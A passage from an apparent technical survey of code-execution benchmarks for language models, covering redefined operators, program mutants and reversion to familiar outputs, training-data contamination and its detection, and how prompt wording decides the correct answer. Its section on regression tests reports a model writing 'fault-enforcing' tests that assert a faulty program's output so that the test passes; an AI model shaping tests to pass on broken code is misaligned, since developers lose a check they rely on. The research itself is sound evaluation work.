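print((X(10) + X(3)).v)
```

Python calls `__add__` to evaluate `+` between two `X` objects. Here `__add__` subtracts, so the program prints 7, although the plus sign suggests 13.

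PLSemanticsBench redefines operators across a whole language. Its programs are written in a small C-like language, and the prompt includes a complete set of formal rules for that language. In one condition, the rules swap the meanings of common operators. For example, `+` subtracts and `-` adds, `*` divides and `/` multiplies, and `<` means "greater than". In another, symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which a model will rarely have seen, replace the operators and keywords, and the rules give each symbol the meaning of the operator or keyword it replaces.

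The main task is to predict the final value of every variable, which is close to output prediction. The 162 human-written programs come from collections such as LeetCode and HumanEval. Random strings replace their meaningful variable names, which removes most of the evidence that Face/Off varies and leaves the operators and code structure.

| Model | Usual operators | Swapped operators | New symbols |
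|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues say in summary that changed rules and more complex programs lower scores by as much as 40 to 60 points, but the table shows losses from 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 92 for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B. Chain of thought did not help with swapped operators. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 25% to 77% under the usual rules, but the model's score with swapped operators fell from 5% to 2%.

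Scores also depended on how the rules were written. The table's results are for rules that describe execution in very small steps. With a second notation, in which each rule covers more of the execution, QwQ's score on swapped operators rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. The operators had the same swapped meanings in both notations, so these scores cannot measure only how strongly a model associates `+` with addition.

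A model from 2025 could follow swapped operators almost perfectly on short programs, but longer programs were harder. On randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual operators, 39% with swapped ones and 47% with new symbols.

### Learning a new rule and overriding an old one

A model could score low on swapped operators because it has trouble learning new rules, even if it doesn't default to the operators' usual meanings. It has to read the unfamiliar rules, find the right one at each step and apply it, and it might do any of these badly.

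Thimmaiah and colleagues first tested whether models could read the rules by asking them to match each formal rule to one of five English descriptions. Most models were close to perfect, including on the swapped rules, but recognising one rule is much easier than applying dozens in sequence.

The new symbols provide a better control. A model needs the rulebook for them just as much, but they have no usual meaning to override. o3-mini's score fell 5 points with new symbols and 37 with swapped operators, so the conflict with familiar meanings seems to account for about 32 points of the second drop. For DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, the drops were 18 and 92 points, which suggests the conflict accounts for about 74.

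The comparison may even understate the effect of the conflict. The swap changes the meaning of 12 operators, while the other condition replaces 20 symbols and keywords, including `while` and the equals sign. Models may also split each unfamiliar character into several tokens. But the comparison could also overstate the effect, because a model can sometimes guess what a new symbol means from its position. For example, in a loop that changes a counter by 1 each time, the operator next to the 1 is probably addition.

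The follow-up by Marinov and colleagues found new symbols harder than swapped operators, the reverse of the earlier result. Models had to predict whether a program would run and, if it was faulty, name the rule it broke. On the human-written programs, swapped operators lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points and new symbols by 32. Each new symbol was a single token this time, so token splitting cannot explain the larger drop.

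The choice of errors probably explains much of the reversal. The benchmark contains 491 working programs and five faulty versions of each:

- a `break` outside a loop
- a `continue` outside a loop
- a division by zero
- a remainder after division by zero
- a variable used before its declaration

Of these, only division by zero directly involves an operator that the swap redefines. A model that missed every such case and got everything else right would lose one item in six, or 16.7 points, close to the median loss of 19. The new symbols also replace `break` and `continue`. Two of the errors depend on these keywords, and Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy fell more on those two errors than on the others.

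Which change lowered scores more also varied with the model. With the coarser of the two notations, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% under the usual rules, 98% with new symbols and 77% with swapped operators. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, answering immediately, scored 45%, 6% and 22%. The stronger model apparently learned the new symbols easily and had trouble only when familiar ones changed meaning. The weaker one struggled to apply any unfamiliar rules, so its results are weak evidence of how strongly the operators' usual meanings influence it.

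Here too, a benchmark could count reversions to the usual meanings by also recording each program's output under the usual rules. If `+` means subtraction, `5 + 3` gives 2, and a model that reverts to addition answers 8. A model that looks up the wrong rule and multiplies answers 15, which is a different error. The benchmark needs operands that give different results under the two rules, since `5 + 0` gives 5 under both.

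## Well-known programs and training-data contamination

A model's training data can raise or lower its score on mutants. Suppose a public web page contains the faulty `sum_list`, the input `[4, 1, 7]` and the answer 5. A model trained on that page may recall the 5 without following the loop. This inflates the score and is called contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies of them in a model's training data. If nobody has published the faulty function, the model may instead answer 12 because the function looks like the many others it has seen that add up a list. Here, familiarity, a model's prior exposure to an algorithm or coding pattern, lowers the score.

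| In the training data | Likely answer to the original | Likely answer to the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Many ordinary list sums | 12, correct | 12, a reversion |
| The original with its answer | 12, correct | 12, a reversion |
| The mutant with its answer | 5, a reversion | 5, correct |

On correct programs, contamination and familiarity are hard to tell apart because both usually lead to the right answer. On mutants, they can offset each other. If a model has memorised half of a published mutant set and would otherwise revert on all of it, it scores 50% and reverts half as often as it would on new items.

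Benchmarks usually avoid contamination by using code that no model has seen. But if the code resembles no known program, the benchmark cannot measure how often a model gives a familiar program's usual output instead of the actual one. A benchmark therefore needs familiar programs to test for this error, and unfamiliar ones to test how well a model traces code that has no usual output.

### Programs sampled from a small language

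To get unfamiliar programs, Yang and colleagues defined a small list-processing language and sampled programs from it at random. Its operations include reading the element at a given position, measuring a list's length, applying an operation to every element, and choosing between two results with an `if`. A grammar specifies which expressions can fill each gap in a program. The sampler picks one of these expressions at random, then fills any gaps inside it the same way until none remain.

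The researchers made `if` and the apply-to-every-element operation five times as likely as most other operations, allowed only integers from −1 to 5, and limited programs to four or five levels of nesting. They rejected trivial code, such as an `if` with two identical branches or a program that returned the same output for all its inputs. They then translated the programs into Python and kept 100, spread evenly over lengths from 4 to 24 lines. Each program came with three inputs made of random lists of three to five numbers. The set is called DSL-List, after "domain-specific language".

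This is one of the programs, with its variables renamed and an input added for illustration:

```python
def f(a, b):
    items = []
    b.pop(0)
    items.append(a)
    b.pop(0)
    for i in range(len(items)):
        items[i] = items[i][-1]
    if a[0] > 1:
        result = items
    else:
        result = b
    return result

f([3, 0, 4], [5, 1, 2])
```

`items` ends up as `[4]`, the last element of `a`, while `b` loses its first two elements and becomes `[2]`. Since 3 is greater than 1, the function returns `[4]`. Changing `>` to `<` makes it return `[2]`, and nothing in the code suggests that either answer is intended.

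Yang and colleagues mutated these programs by the same procedure as the common list functions. The table shows four of their ten models.

| Model | Correct, originals | Correct, mutants | Reversion, originals | Reversion, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 45.8% | 45.5% | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85.7% | 87.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 93.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
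| o3-mini | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On DSL-List's sampled programs, the two reversion rates for DeepSeek-Coder 33B differ by 0.6 points, compared with 51.7 on the common functions. DSL-List is a useful control because accuracy did not fall on it. If mutants were harder simply because any edit makes code harder to follow, accuracy should have fallen there too.

Scores on the two sets are harder to compare. DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored about twice as high on the common functions as on the sampled programs, but guessing doesn't explain the whole gap. By the simple model used earlier for reversion, it traced about 48% of the common functions' mutants. It answered 37.3% of all these mutants correctly, so it was right on roughly three quarters of those it traced, far above its 45.8% score on the sampled programs. The sampled programs therefore seem harder to trace as well as impossible to guess,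 which would not be surprising for code with pointless steps such as wrapping a list in another list.

### Contest problems from before and after the cutoff

Another way to avoid contamination is to use code published after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Yang and colleagues collected highly ranked solutions to LeetCode contests and formed two sets of problems. The first has 184 problems from May to August 2023, before the cutoffs of all ten models they tested, and the second has 190 from August 2024 to January 2025, after those cutoffs. Each problem consists of a solution and an input from the contest question's public tests. A model could have seen an older problem's contest question in training, along with solutions to it and even the expected output for that input.

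The last column below is the reversion rate on mutants minus the rate on originals.

| Model | Problems | Correct, originals | Correct, mutants | Difference in reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Before cutoff | 46.8% | 24.0% | 19.2 |
| | After cutoff | 34.5% | 25.5% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Before cutoff | 80.4% | 68.0% | 14.2 |
| | After cutoff | 75.8% | 69.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | Before cutoff | 91.2% | 77.9% | 10.8 |
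| | After cutoff | 89.4% | 79.6% | 4.9 |
| o3-mini | Before cutoff | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0 |
| | After cutoff | 99.8% | 99.9% | −0.1 |

On the originals, GPT-4o scored only 1.8 points lower after the cutoff. With fewer than 200 problems in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so it could easily be chance. The originals alone therefore give little evidence that GPT-4o depended on anything it had seen before. But on mutants of the new problems it scored 79.6%, almost 10 points below its score on the originals, and it still reverted more often on mutants.

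GPT-4o could not have memorised solutions written after its training data ended. Yang and colleagues suggest that new contest solutions still contain familiar code because people keep writing the same patterns. One solution they print starts by counting how often each number occurs, as many older programs do.

DeepSeek-Coder 33B shows clearer signs of contamination. Its accuracy was 12.3 points lower on originals from after the cutoff, but 1.5 points higher on mutants. If the newer problems were simply harder, its accuracy on mutants should have fallen too. The difference in reversion also fell, from 19.2 points to 3.2. For GPT-4o, this difference roughly halved, so exposure to the particular problems may account for about half of its bias on the older set, and familiar patterns for the rest. That split is rough because the two sets contain different programs.

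Recent contest solutions are good material for a benchmark that counts reversions, because they have an evident purpose and a model can't have seen them if they were published after its training cutoff. The "after cutoff" set ends in January 2025, so any model with a later cutoff may have trained on it.

### Letting the model choose

o3-mini hardly ever reverted on any of these sets, so its answers reveal nothing about which programs it found familiar. Yang and colleagues had a second test that still does. They showed a model both programs in a matched pair with one input, and asked it to pick the program it was more confident about and predict that program's output. The prompt did not mention mutations. They ran every problem twice, with the order of the programs swapped, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

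The table shows how often four of the models chose the original.

| Model | Common functions | Older contest problems | Newer contest problems | Sampled programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 79.0% | 60.7% | 59.9% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 93.6% | 85.6% | 54.9% |
| QwQ 32B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 89.3% | 52.5% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 89.4% | 85.0% | 50.8% |

The ten models chose the original over the mutant 79% to 99% of the time for common functions and 47% to 56% of the time for sampled programs. o3-mini chose the original common function 97.4% of the time, though it could trace almost every mutant correctly. Evidently a model can recognise the familiar version without that affecting its answer.

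Yang and colleagues read the preference as a sign that the originals resemble the training data and the mutants do not. The models could also have detected the bug. A slicing function that leaves out the first element looks wrong, so a cautious reader might prefer the version without the apparent error. That reader would have no such reason to prefer either version of a sampled program, since neither looks wrong, so this explanation fits the results equally well.

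Under either explanation, a benchmark builder can use the choice test as a filter. If several capable models choose the original and the mutant equally often, the pair probably has no evident intended output, and the builder could move it to the unfamiliar set.

The answers that followed a choice of the mutant are less informative. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B reverted in 69.2% of those cases, compared with 26.1% when it saw the mutant alone. But it chose the mutant only 3.2% of the time, so the 69.2% is based on about 20 answers.

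### Detecting memorised code

Benchmark builders cannot easily identify and discard the items a model has trained on, because most developers do not publish their training data. Outsiders have to infer exposure from the model itself, and the available methods are weak on code.

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan et al., 2026) describes a competition to detect whether a code file was in a model's training data. Entrants could inspect the model's internals. The organisers kept only files that a simple word-based classifier had misclassified, so that entrants could not rely on telltale keywords. They scored each method by how often it would rank a random training file above a random unseen one, where guessing gives 50%. The winner reached 77.3% on StarCoder2-3B and 75.3% on Mellum, which entrants could not practise on. Methods that used only the probability the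 model assigned to the text scored between 56% and 61%.

Those were whole files, and one team found that cutting files to their first 200 or 300 tokens made detection worse. `sum_list` is much shorter than that. A builder would also have to choose a detection threshold. Katzy and colleagues point out that a threshold strict enough to flag only files that were almost certainly in training finds few of the training files, while a looser one also discards unseen files.

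La Malfa and colleagues encountered a related problem in 2024 with their Fibonacci and Padovan functions. They tried a detector designed for ordinary text, which examines the tokens to which a model assigns the lowest probability. The two functions had the same unlikely tokens, so the detector could not distinguish the famous algorithm from its variation. They suggest that code is so regular that an unlikely token is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised the program.

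Comparing text can fail in another way, because a model can reproduce what a function does in quite different code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave models the opening of a function from their training data and asked them to complete it. A coding agent then ran the completion and the real function on the same inputs. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

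- the completion matched its behaviour on at least 80% of the inputs
- the two texts had little in common
- a closely related model that had not trained on that data failed to reproduce the behaviour

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three criteria. A text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the agent flagged by running the code. The researchers had selected functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules, so the rates may not apply to ordinary code. Still, searching for copied text is not enough to rule out contamination.

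The third condition can also separate contamination from familiarity. In most cases, Meeus and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before it trained on the data in question. Both checkpoints can sum a list, but only the later one has trained on that data. If both were tested on the same mutants, reversions that appear in both would point to familiarity, and correct answers that appear only after exposure to the mutant set would point to contamination. This test requires a developer that releases its checkpoints and training data, which rules out most leading models.

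Other tests need only a model's replies. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) altered prompts in small ways a human reader would ignore and recorded the largest drop in performance from one level of alteration to the next. A model that had merely memorised an answer should fail abruptly after a slight alteration. Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, scored 0.2 to 0.4 on this measure, while other program-repair benchmarks scored 0.5 to 0.8. But Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score may also mean that a model lacks the knowledge to solve the altered problem.

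The method doesn't apply directly to mutants because their small alterations change the correct answer. A model that relies on memory may therefore keep giving the original program's answer.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) uses the style and speed of replies to software-repair problems to detect contamination. In 15 trials classed as contaminated, the model gave its solution without reasoning, in 5.8 seconds on average. In 30 others, it reasoned first and took 18.5 seconds. The model reasoned as usual on one problem that earlier reports had marked as contaminated, and the paper concludes that contamination depends on the model and the date as well as the problem. For output prediction, a quick reply is weaker evidence of contamination. A model may immediately answer 12 for `sum_list` because it has learned the pattern of summing a list, even if it has never seen the item.

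Mutants can also be used to test for recall. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) asked Claude to reconstruct programs for industrial controllers from records of their inputs and outputs. The programs were public, so Claude might have been reciting them from memory. To check, the researchers replaced ten of them with published mutants and kept the original names. On new inputs, the reconstructed programs agreed with the mutants on 98.1% of control cycles and with the originals on 40.9%.

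That is good evidence against recitation in this task, but the task made recitation easy to correct, because Claude could check each program against the record up to three times and a recited original would have failed. In output prediction, a model gets no such feedback if it answers with the original program's output.

### Models trained on execution data

Training on execution traces changes which programs are familiar to a model, especially when the traced programs include mutants. Rahmani describes CodeExecutor, a 2023 model whose developers generated training programs by mutation and recorded each program's variables line by line. Such training exposes a model to small faults and their literal outputs, so a mutant of a common function is more familiar to it than it was to DeepSeek-Coder.

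Code World Model's training could push it toward either the literal or the intended output. According to *CWM*, Meta's team also trained it on 3 million records of an AI agent working on software projects. In 45% of these records, the agent had to repair a bug that the team had deliberately introduced, and in 12% of all records the bug was a replaced operator. Learning to undo a changed operator could encourage a model to think of the program as it should have been. The traces encourage it to follow the program as written, since they record literal outputs. Measuring this model's reversion rate would show which influence is stronger.

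The team also had another language model rewrite traces as plain-English explanations, including about 75 million for standalone functions. An explanation can mention a step's purpose, such as keeping a heap in order, and the model may then mistakenly describe the intended result instead of the actual one. The team discarded every explanation whose final output differed from the recorded one, which would have removed any such errors that changed the final output.

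It is unclear how well the resulting skill generalizes. Rahmani cites work in which training on traces of human-written functions made models worse, possibly because they had learned the format of a trace instead of how code executes. A benchmark with both familiar and sampled programs could help test this. If trace training raised scores on mutants of common functions but not on sampled programs, the model would probably have learned those functions' faults rather than a general way of tracing code.

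### Keeping a published set useful

New benchmarks often reuse public code. *The Path Not Taken* (2026), which tests whether models can predict which parts of a program run, takes its programs from CRUXEval and two other public collections and lists contamination among its limitations. Chen and colleagues made their own inputs for existing programs, but note that models may still know the source code or the algorithm, and that they have not measured the extent of contamination. They also warn that developers can tune models to any public benchmark, and recommend holding back both programs and inputs for future tests.

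One response to contamination is a dynamic benchmark, which changes its items for each evaluation. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark (Still) Useful?*, rewrote CRUXEval's functions without changing their outputs. They renamed variables, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, wrote constants as arithmetic expressions (5 became `7 - 2`) and added conditions that are always true.

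To simulate contamination, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, on CRUXEval itself. Its score on the published version roughly tripled, but its score on a version that combined new loops, rewritten constants and random variable names barely changed. The model had apparently associated the answers with the exact text of the functions. These changes might affect a larger model less, since Meeus and colleagues found more functional memorisation in a 32-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

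The size of the score drops that Guan and colleagues report for ordinary models is less reliable. Rewriting constants lowered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's score from 65.5% to 40.3%, but only 455 of the 800 functions had a constant to rewrite. The comparison appears to be between the score on those 455 and the score on all 800, and functions with constants may have been harder to begin with. Replacing names affected 785 functions and lowered most models' scores by only one to three points.

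Rewriting also makes reversion harder to measure. Random names protect the benchmark, but they remove some of the evidence of what a program is for, which weakens the effect the benchmark is meant to detect. And because rewriting does not change the output, a model that still recognises the item can give the memorised answer and be right.

Changing the answer avoids this. Suppose the published item is the faulty `sum_list`, which skips the last element and returns 5 on `[4, 1, 7]`. For a new evaluation, the builder makes a mutant that skips the first element instead, and uses the input `[2, 6, 9]`. The possible answers now indicate their likely sources:

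| Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 15 | Tracing the new mutant |
| 17 | Familiarity with list sums |
| 8 | Memory of the old fault, applied to the new input |
| 5 | Memory of the published answer |

A builder can change the input, the mutant or the program, or keep the items private. Each leaves something exposed:

| Protection | What stays exposed |
|---|---|
| Fresh inputs | The program and its fault |
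| New mutants from a new random seed | The original program and the kinds of change |
| Newly sampled programs | The grammar and the style of code |
| Private items | Whatever the evaluator sends to a model's provider |

Fresh inputs are the easiest option, and they can make a large difference, as GPT-5.2's drop on new CRUXEval inputs showed. The benchmark's builder has to check that the literal and intended outputs still differ on each new input. A model that has learned that a summing function skips the last element has less to work out, but it still has to add the right numbers.

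Changing the seed, the number that starts a random generator, produces a new test set by the same method. This avoids contamination better for sampled programs than for mutants of common functions. A short function has only a few possible one-step faults, so a developer could train a model on all of them. The small list-processing language allows far too many programs for that, but a developer could still train on millions of samples, and the code would become familiar to the model. To keep comparisons fair, the evaluator should use the same seed for every model and publish it only afterwards.

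Keeping items private gives the strongest protection against contamination, but only until someone uses them, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the programs to its provider, which could keep them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the items, which is a problem when the intended output is a matter of judgement. A benchmark's builder can create all the items in the same way, publish a sample and keep the rest private. If earlier models did equally well on both sets but a later model does much better on the public one, contamination is the likely reason.

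## Wording the question so that one answer is correct

Even an item that no model has seen before needs a request that settles which answer is right. Whether 12 is an error for the faulty `sum_list` depends on what the evaluator asked:

| Request | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete `assert sum_list([4, 1, 7]) == ??` so that it passes | 5 | With 12, the assertion raises an error |
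| What does `print(sum_list([4, 1, 7]))` print when run exactly as written? | 5 | The wording rules out repairing the loop |
| What should `sum_list([4, 1, 7])` return? | 5 or 12 | "Should" can ask for a prediction or for the function's purpose |

The assertion request needs the words "so that it passes". Programmers write assertions to state what a function ought to return, so that a faulty function fails, and someone told only to complete the assertion might therefore write 12. The printing request needs an explicit `print`, because a script that only calls `sum_list([4, 1, 7])` displays nothing.

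The wording "so that it passes" also has a loophole, since `== sum_list([4, 1, 7])` passes too. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which introduced the contest benchmark of that name, closes the loophole by requiring a plainly written value with "no function calls".

### Prompts in published benchmarks

| Prompt | Key words | Room for the intended output |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, GPT models answering at once | "output when executing the code" | Very little |
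| CRUXEval, GPT models reasoning first | "What should the output of this code be" | Some |
| CRUXEval, Code Llama reasoning first | "the output of executing the function" | Little |
| LiveCodeBench, execution task | "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete" | None |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | "the execution output corresponding to the given input" | Little |

The phrase "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete" also appears in CRUXEval's prompt for immediate answers, but there it follows an instruction to output no extra information. Read strictly, this wording only forbids remarks about the bug, and the rest of the prompt has to establish whether the literal or the intended output is correct. LiveCodeBench attaches the same phrase to the requested output, so the literal output is the correct answer.

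In CRUXEval's reasoning prompt for GPT models, the task is to determine what the output should be "so that the assertion is correct". For `sum_list`, "correct" could mean that the assertion passes or that it states the true sum. GPT-4 was given this wording when it failed the `removeprefix` problem, so its tidy answer may partly reflect how it read the question.

The change of wording also complicates the comparison between GPT-4's scores with and without written reasoning. The effect was probably small, because few CRUXEval functions have an evident purpose. On mutants, the same two prompts could make reasoning look less useful than it is, because the prompt that asks for reasoning also words the question more loosely.

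Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's prompt has a different weakness. It begins "Simulate the Execution", but its worked example gives only the call `sumEvenNumbers([1,2,3,4])` and the answer 6. Without the function's code there is nothing to simulate, so the example demonstrates answering from the function's name.

### Asking for the intended output

LiveCodeBench has a separate test-output prediction task, which gives the model a problem description and an input but no solution. For the description "return the sum of the numbers in the list" and the input `[4, 1, 7]`, the only correct answer is 12. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this task from CRUXEval's, which supplies the code.

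Their method has a model write both a program and pseudocode, an informal outline of the algorithm. It runs the program, has the model simulate the pseudocode, and takes a vote over several attempts. On 442 problems, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 65.8% from the description alone and 81.1% with this method. In a smaller test, when the model's program was faulty, running it gave the expected output 39.4% of the time, while simulating the pseudocode did so 53.9% of the time. Running a program reliably gives its literal output, but that doesn't help when the program is wrong and the question is about the intended output.

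A prompt can also show faulty code and still have 12 as its correct answer. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the model a task description and a solution labeled as incorrect. The model has to find an input that exposes the bug and "derive the correct output based on the Task Description logic". Under this wording, the description determines the correct output even when the code produces a different one.

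The description still has to determine a single output. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, gives the example of sorting records when two have the same key and the description doesn't specify their order. A test that expects one particular order adds an unstated requirement. Such an input doesn't belong in the benchmark because it has no single intended output.

### What models write in test oracles

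A test oracle is the part of a test, usually an assertion, that specifies what the result should be. Researchers who study oracles ask whether models record a program's actual behaviour or its expected behaviour. This is nearly the same as the distinction between literal and intended output.

Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, turned ten real Java bugs into plain-language requirements and had five models write oracles from those alone. The oracles agreed more with the requirements than with the software's behaviour. This is expected, since the models had no code to copy from, and a study of ten bugs is only a pilot.

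Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, took methods from 24 Java repositories and made mutants of them. They showed models the code of each version with a correct or a wrong assertion, and asked them to say in one word whether the assertion was correct. An assertion counted as correct if it matched the original program, whichever version the model saw. With `sum_list`, 12 would be correct even if the model saw the faulty loop.

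The table gives accuracy when the prompt included the whole class and its documentation. The GPT-5-mini results come from a later revision, which reports only correct assertions for that model.

| Model | Correct assertion, original code | Correct assertion, mutant | Wrong assertion, original code | Wrong assertion, mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% | 62.5% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
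| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% | 81.1% | 96.1% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% | – | – |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was a mutant, and GPT-5-mini lost 27 points. The paper concludes that models follow the implementation instead of the expected behaviour.

The last two columns suggest a partly different explanation. When shown a mutant, the four older models also rejected wrong assertions more often, by 11 to 29 points. For DeepSeek V3, rejections rose by about 16 points for correct assertions and 15 for wrong ones. A model would also produce this pattern if it detected that something was wrong and answered "incorrect" regardless of the assertion. An assertion that matches the mutant's output, such as 5 for the faulty `sum_list`, would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that follows the code should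 accept it. The wrong assertions had failed on the original code, but they were not chosen to match the mutant.

The question is also ambiguous. "Is the following assertion correct?" can mean "will it pass?" or "does it state the right behaviour?" When a faulty loop keeps the program from returning the intended 12, an assertion that expects 12 will fail even though it states the right behaviour. The researchers warned GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy, and the pattern stayed the same, but such a warning leaves both meanings open.

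*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports a later experiment that used faulty solutions models had written themselves. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Chain-of-thought prompting appeared to make no difference. The five models included GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

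Seeing the code evidently hurt performance, but detection rates combine two skills, choosing an input that exposes the fault and predicting the intended output. A test misses the fault in `sum_list` if it expects 5 instead of 12 for `[4, 1, 7]`, and also if it uses an input such as `[4, 1, 0]`, for which the faulty and intended outputs are both 5. Output prediction avoids this problem because the benchmark chooses the input.

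### Regression tests that preserve a fault

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied tests meant to protect existing behaviour against later changes. They injected faults into 145 past code changes from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the library's own tests missed but that some model-written test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the faulty new code, and it wrote a test for the changed lines.

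The researchers ran each test on the faulty and the correct version:

| Passes on faulty code | Passes on correct code | Kind of test | Share, by library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fault-enforcing | 8.4–16.9% |
| No | Yes | Fault-revealing | 2.4–4.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Weak | 41.4–69.5% |
| No | No | Invalid | 15.9–37.0% |

If a faulty `sum_list` returns 5 for `[4, 1, 7]`, a test that expects 5 is fault-enforcing, and one that expects the correct sum, 12, is fault-revealing. In one SciPy case, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, and the generated test required an ordinary call to raise an error.

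Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by 3.5 to 6.5 times, but the procedure favoured them. The model saw the result of running its test and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed on the faulty code. If it first asserted 12 and the faulty code returned 5, it would see a failure and could change the number to 5. Only tests that still failed after the last turn could count as fault-revealing. Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge that this rule contributes to the gap. The procedure in effect asked for an assertion that passes and let the model find the answer by running the code, so the ratio is weak evidence of which value the model would have chosen unaided.

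This may explain why Haroon and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that failing tests nearly always fitted the original program. They allowed one repair, and only for tests that did not compile, so an expected value of 12 would have remained. Their figure of over 99% also covers only the tests that failed, about a fifth of the 119,163 that the models wrote for changed programs. The rest passed on the changed code, though many may not have exercised the change.

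### Asking the same model both questions

None of these studies asked one model for both outputs of the same program. A benchmark could do so with two prompts that differ in a single sentence:

- **Shared opening:** This code may contain a mistake.
- **Literal question:** What value does `sum_list([4, 1, 7])` return when the code runs exactly as written?
- **Intended question:** What value would `sum_list([4, 1, 7])` return if the function did what its name and form indicate?

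The model should get the questions in separate conversations, because seeing them together would reveal that the answers probably differ. If it gives only 5 or 12, there are four outcomes:

| Answer to literal question | Answer to intended question | Ability | Reading of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | Can find both outputs | Follows both requests |
| 12 | 12 | Recognises the purpose, but may be unable to trace the loop | May have ignored the word "exactly" |
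| 5 | 5 | Can trace the loop, but may not recognise the purpose | May have treated both questions as requests to run the code |
| 12 | 5 | Can probably find both outputs | Seems to have confused the requests |

Any other value, such as 4, is an ordinary error and needs its own count.

An answer of 12 to both questions is the hardest to interpret. The evaluator can then ask the model to simulate the code line by line. If the model now answers 5, it was able to trace the loop all along. If it still answers 12, it may be miscounting, and the controls for off-by-one errors apply.

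If a model answers 5 to both questions, the item may be flawed. When several capable models give the literal output after being asked for the intended one, the function's purpose is probably not evident, and the builder should reconsider the recorded answer. This check would be useful for automatically generated mutants.

The control can be tested on imaginary models whose behaviour is known:

| Imaginary model | 5, then 12 | 12, then 12 | 5, then 5 | 12, then 5 |
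|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both requests | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always gives the familiar sum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always traces the code | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Picks 5 or 12 at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The control separates the first three, but the random model appears to follow both requests a quarter of the time, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence. Over many items, the evaluator can compare how often the model gives the intended output under each question. A model that gives it 90% of the time when asked for the intended output and 15% of the time when asked for the literal output is responding to the wording. For the random model, both rates are 50%.

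The benchmark should also ask the same two questions about the original programs, where both answers are 12. If a model answers 5 for one of these, the warning may have led it to treat a correct program as faulty.

### Settings that change the task

A model with access to a Python interpreter can run `sum_list` and report 5 without following the loop. Evaluators should disable tools for output prediction and say that they did. They should also state whether the model could reason before answering and at what level of effort, because a model that can't write out a trace is more likely to have to guess.

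Gu and colleagues included worked examples in the prompts for most models because the models' answers were otherwise hard to parse. On a sample of CRUXEval, however, examples lowered the GPT models' scores, so they gave those models none. The published scores were therefore obtained with different prompts for different models. For a benchmark of mutants, an example with a faulty function and its literal output would make the request very clear, but it would also prompt the model to look for faults.

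Warnings should also make clear which answer is correct. The warning about exceptions in the study by Spiess and colleagues helped because it made an error an acceptable answer. A warning that code may contain a bug is less clear, since a reader could respond by reporting the bug's effect or by correcting for it. Such a warning works best with an explicit request to run the code as written.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska told most of their models when a prediction was wrong and let them try again, for up to five rounds. Telling a model that 12 is wrong gives it a strong hint to look at the loop bound, so an evaluator who allows retries should report first answers separately.

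Gu and colleagues noticed that slight changes to a prompt could make GPT-4 fail examples it had solved. Publishing the complete prompt lets others repeat the test. Repeating it with a second wording that has the same meaning shows how much the score depends on phrasing.

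## Scoring final answers, including annotated and double answers

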